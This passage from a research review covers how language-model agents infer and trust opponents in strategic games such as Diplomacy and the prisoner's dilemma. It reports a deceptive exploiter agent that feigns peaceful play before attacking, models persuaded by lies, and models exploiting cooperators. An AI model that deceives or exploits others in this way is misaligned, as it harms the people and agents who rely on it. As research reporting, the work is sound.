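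GPT-4 and Claude 2 disarmed and scored well when they played copies of themselves. Mukobi and colleagues then added an exploiter, which played like an ordinary GPT-4 player until the others had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest. Near the end, or once it held more than ten centres, it disarmed to collect its points. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming beside an openly aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it, and the researchers called them "extremely dovish and credulous". The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

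*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had later models play the standard game and rate every other country on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Ratings typically fell as a country's army grew, so these models did respond to a visible threat. OpenAI's o3 was an exception among the strong players, keeping good relations while it built a large army. The researchers suspected that these good relations made o3 reluctant to attack, and tested this by running games without messages. In those games, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when countries could negotiate.

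Messages could still change a rating. In another experiment, six countries played by Mistral Small initially regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of messages to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But Mistral Small is a small model, and standard Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so this experiment doesn't repeat the 2023 test. A repeat would put the same late-attacking exploiter among current models under the welfare scoring.

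Other experiments suggest that some models now make the opposite mistake. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model gave up on a partner that would have cooperated again, and two of the 2024 models in the stag hunt with a traitor never hunted stag again after a betrayal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) estimated how much weight agents built on Gemini Pro gave to other players' payoffs. That weight dropped almost to zero as soon as an opponent stopped cooperating.

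### Prompts, personas and training

Yao and colleagues also show that a prompt can supply much of an agent's starting belief about its opponents. Their agents competed for a shared resource or chose how much to produce. When instructed to maximise the current round's profit, they settled into the Nash equilibrium. They came close to the best joint outcome when the prompt included an explanation of how everyone could gain by bidding less, along with advice to match low bids and punish exploitation. This prompt implied that opponents might reciprocate. Where it left out the opponents' payoffs, the agents assumed these matched their own.

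Personas have less consistent effects. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 characters to play, such as a forgiving tradeswoman and a cynic. Each model played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, with conversation in Portuguese. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most reliably, but Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated in most sessions whatever the character, while two Gemma models varied. The 160 sessions cover each combination of character, model and randomness setting only once, so differences between characters are based on few games. Leon and colleagues also cite Proverbio and others (2025), who found more cooperation with English prompts than with Arabic or Mandarin ones.

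Training greatly affects how often a model cooperates, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports cooperation rates in a group contribution game without communication of 100 per cent for Claude, 96 for Gemini, 64 for DeepSeek, 16 for Grok and 0 for Qwen.

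These differences can change from one generation of a company's models to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers on 38 games. The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Newer generations were more cooperative than older ones in some model families and less cooperative in others. A developer who moves an agent to a newer model may therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats strangers.

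A model's cooperation rate is only indirect evidence of what it believes about other players. A model that always contributes may expect others to do the same, or its training may have made it contribute whatever it expects. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the model before each move what it expects the others to do, as Aoyagi and colleagues did with people, and check whether changing that prediction changes the move.

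### Small models and short games

The most detailed evidence comes from small models because researchers need access to a network's internal activity, which companies don't give for their strongest systems. Every model in this section is smaller or older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, and there are signs that stronger models infer more. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did in repeated rock-paper-scissors because they spotted opponents' patterns much earlier. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) had found that models applied human-like rules of thumb more rigidly than people did and adapted less when the game changed.

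Better inference won't necessarily make models more cooperative. In the 14-billion-parameter model's games, it would have helped the model with tit-for-tat but also led it to exploit unconditional cooperators sooner. Stronger models may also reason differently about copies of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

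The games also differ from most situations in which an agent would meet strangers. The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat are famous, so a model may recognise them from its training text instead of working out how an unfamiliar opponent plays. The opponents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games and Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games followed fixed rules, whereas a real counterpart might study the model and adapt.

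Longer games could help or hinder a model's inferences about its opponent. They provide more evidence, but Sobotka and colleagues' models used new evidence less well as play went on. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, the record covered only the last ten rounds, so after round 11 it no longer included tit-for-tat's opening cooperation, the one move that always distinguishes it from a constant defector. A model shown the whole match would still see that move, and in Sobotka and colleagues' tests the opponent's first move was among the easiest to recover from the network's activity.
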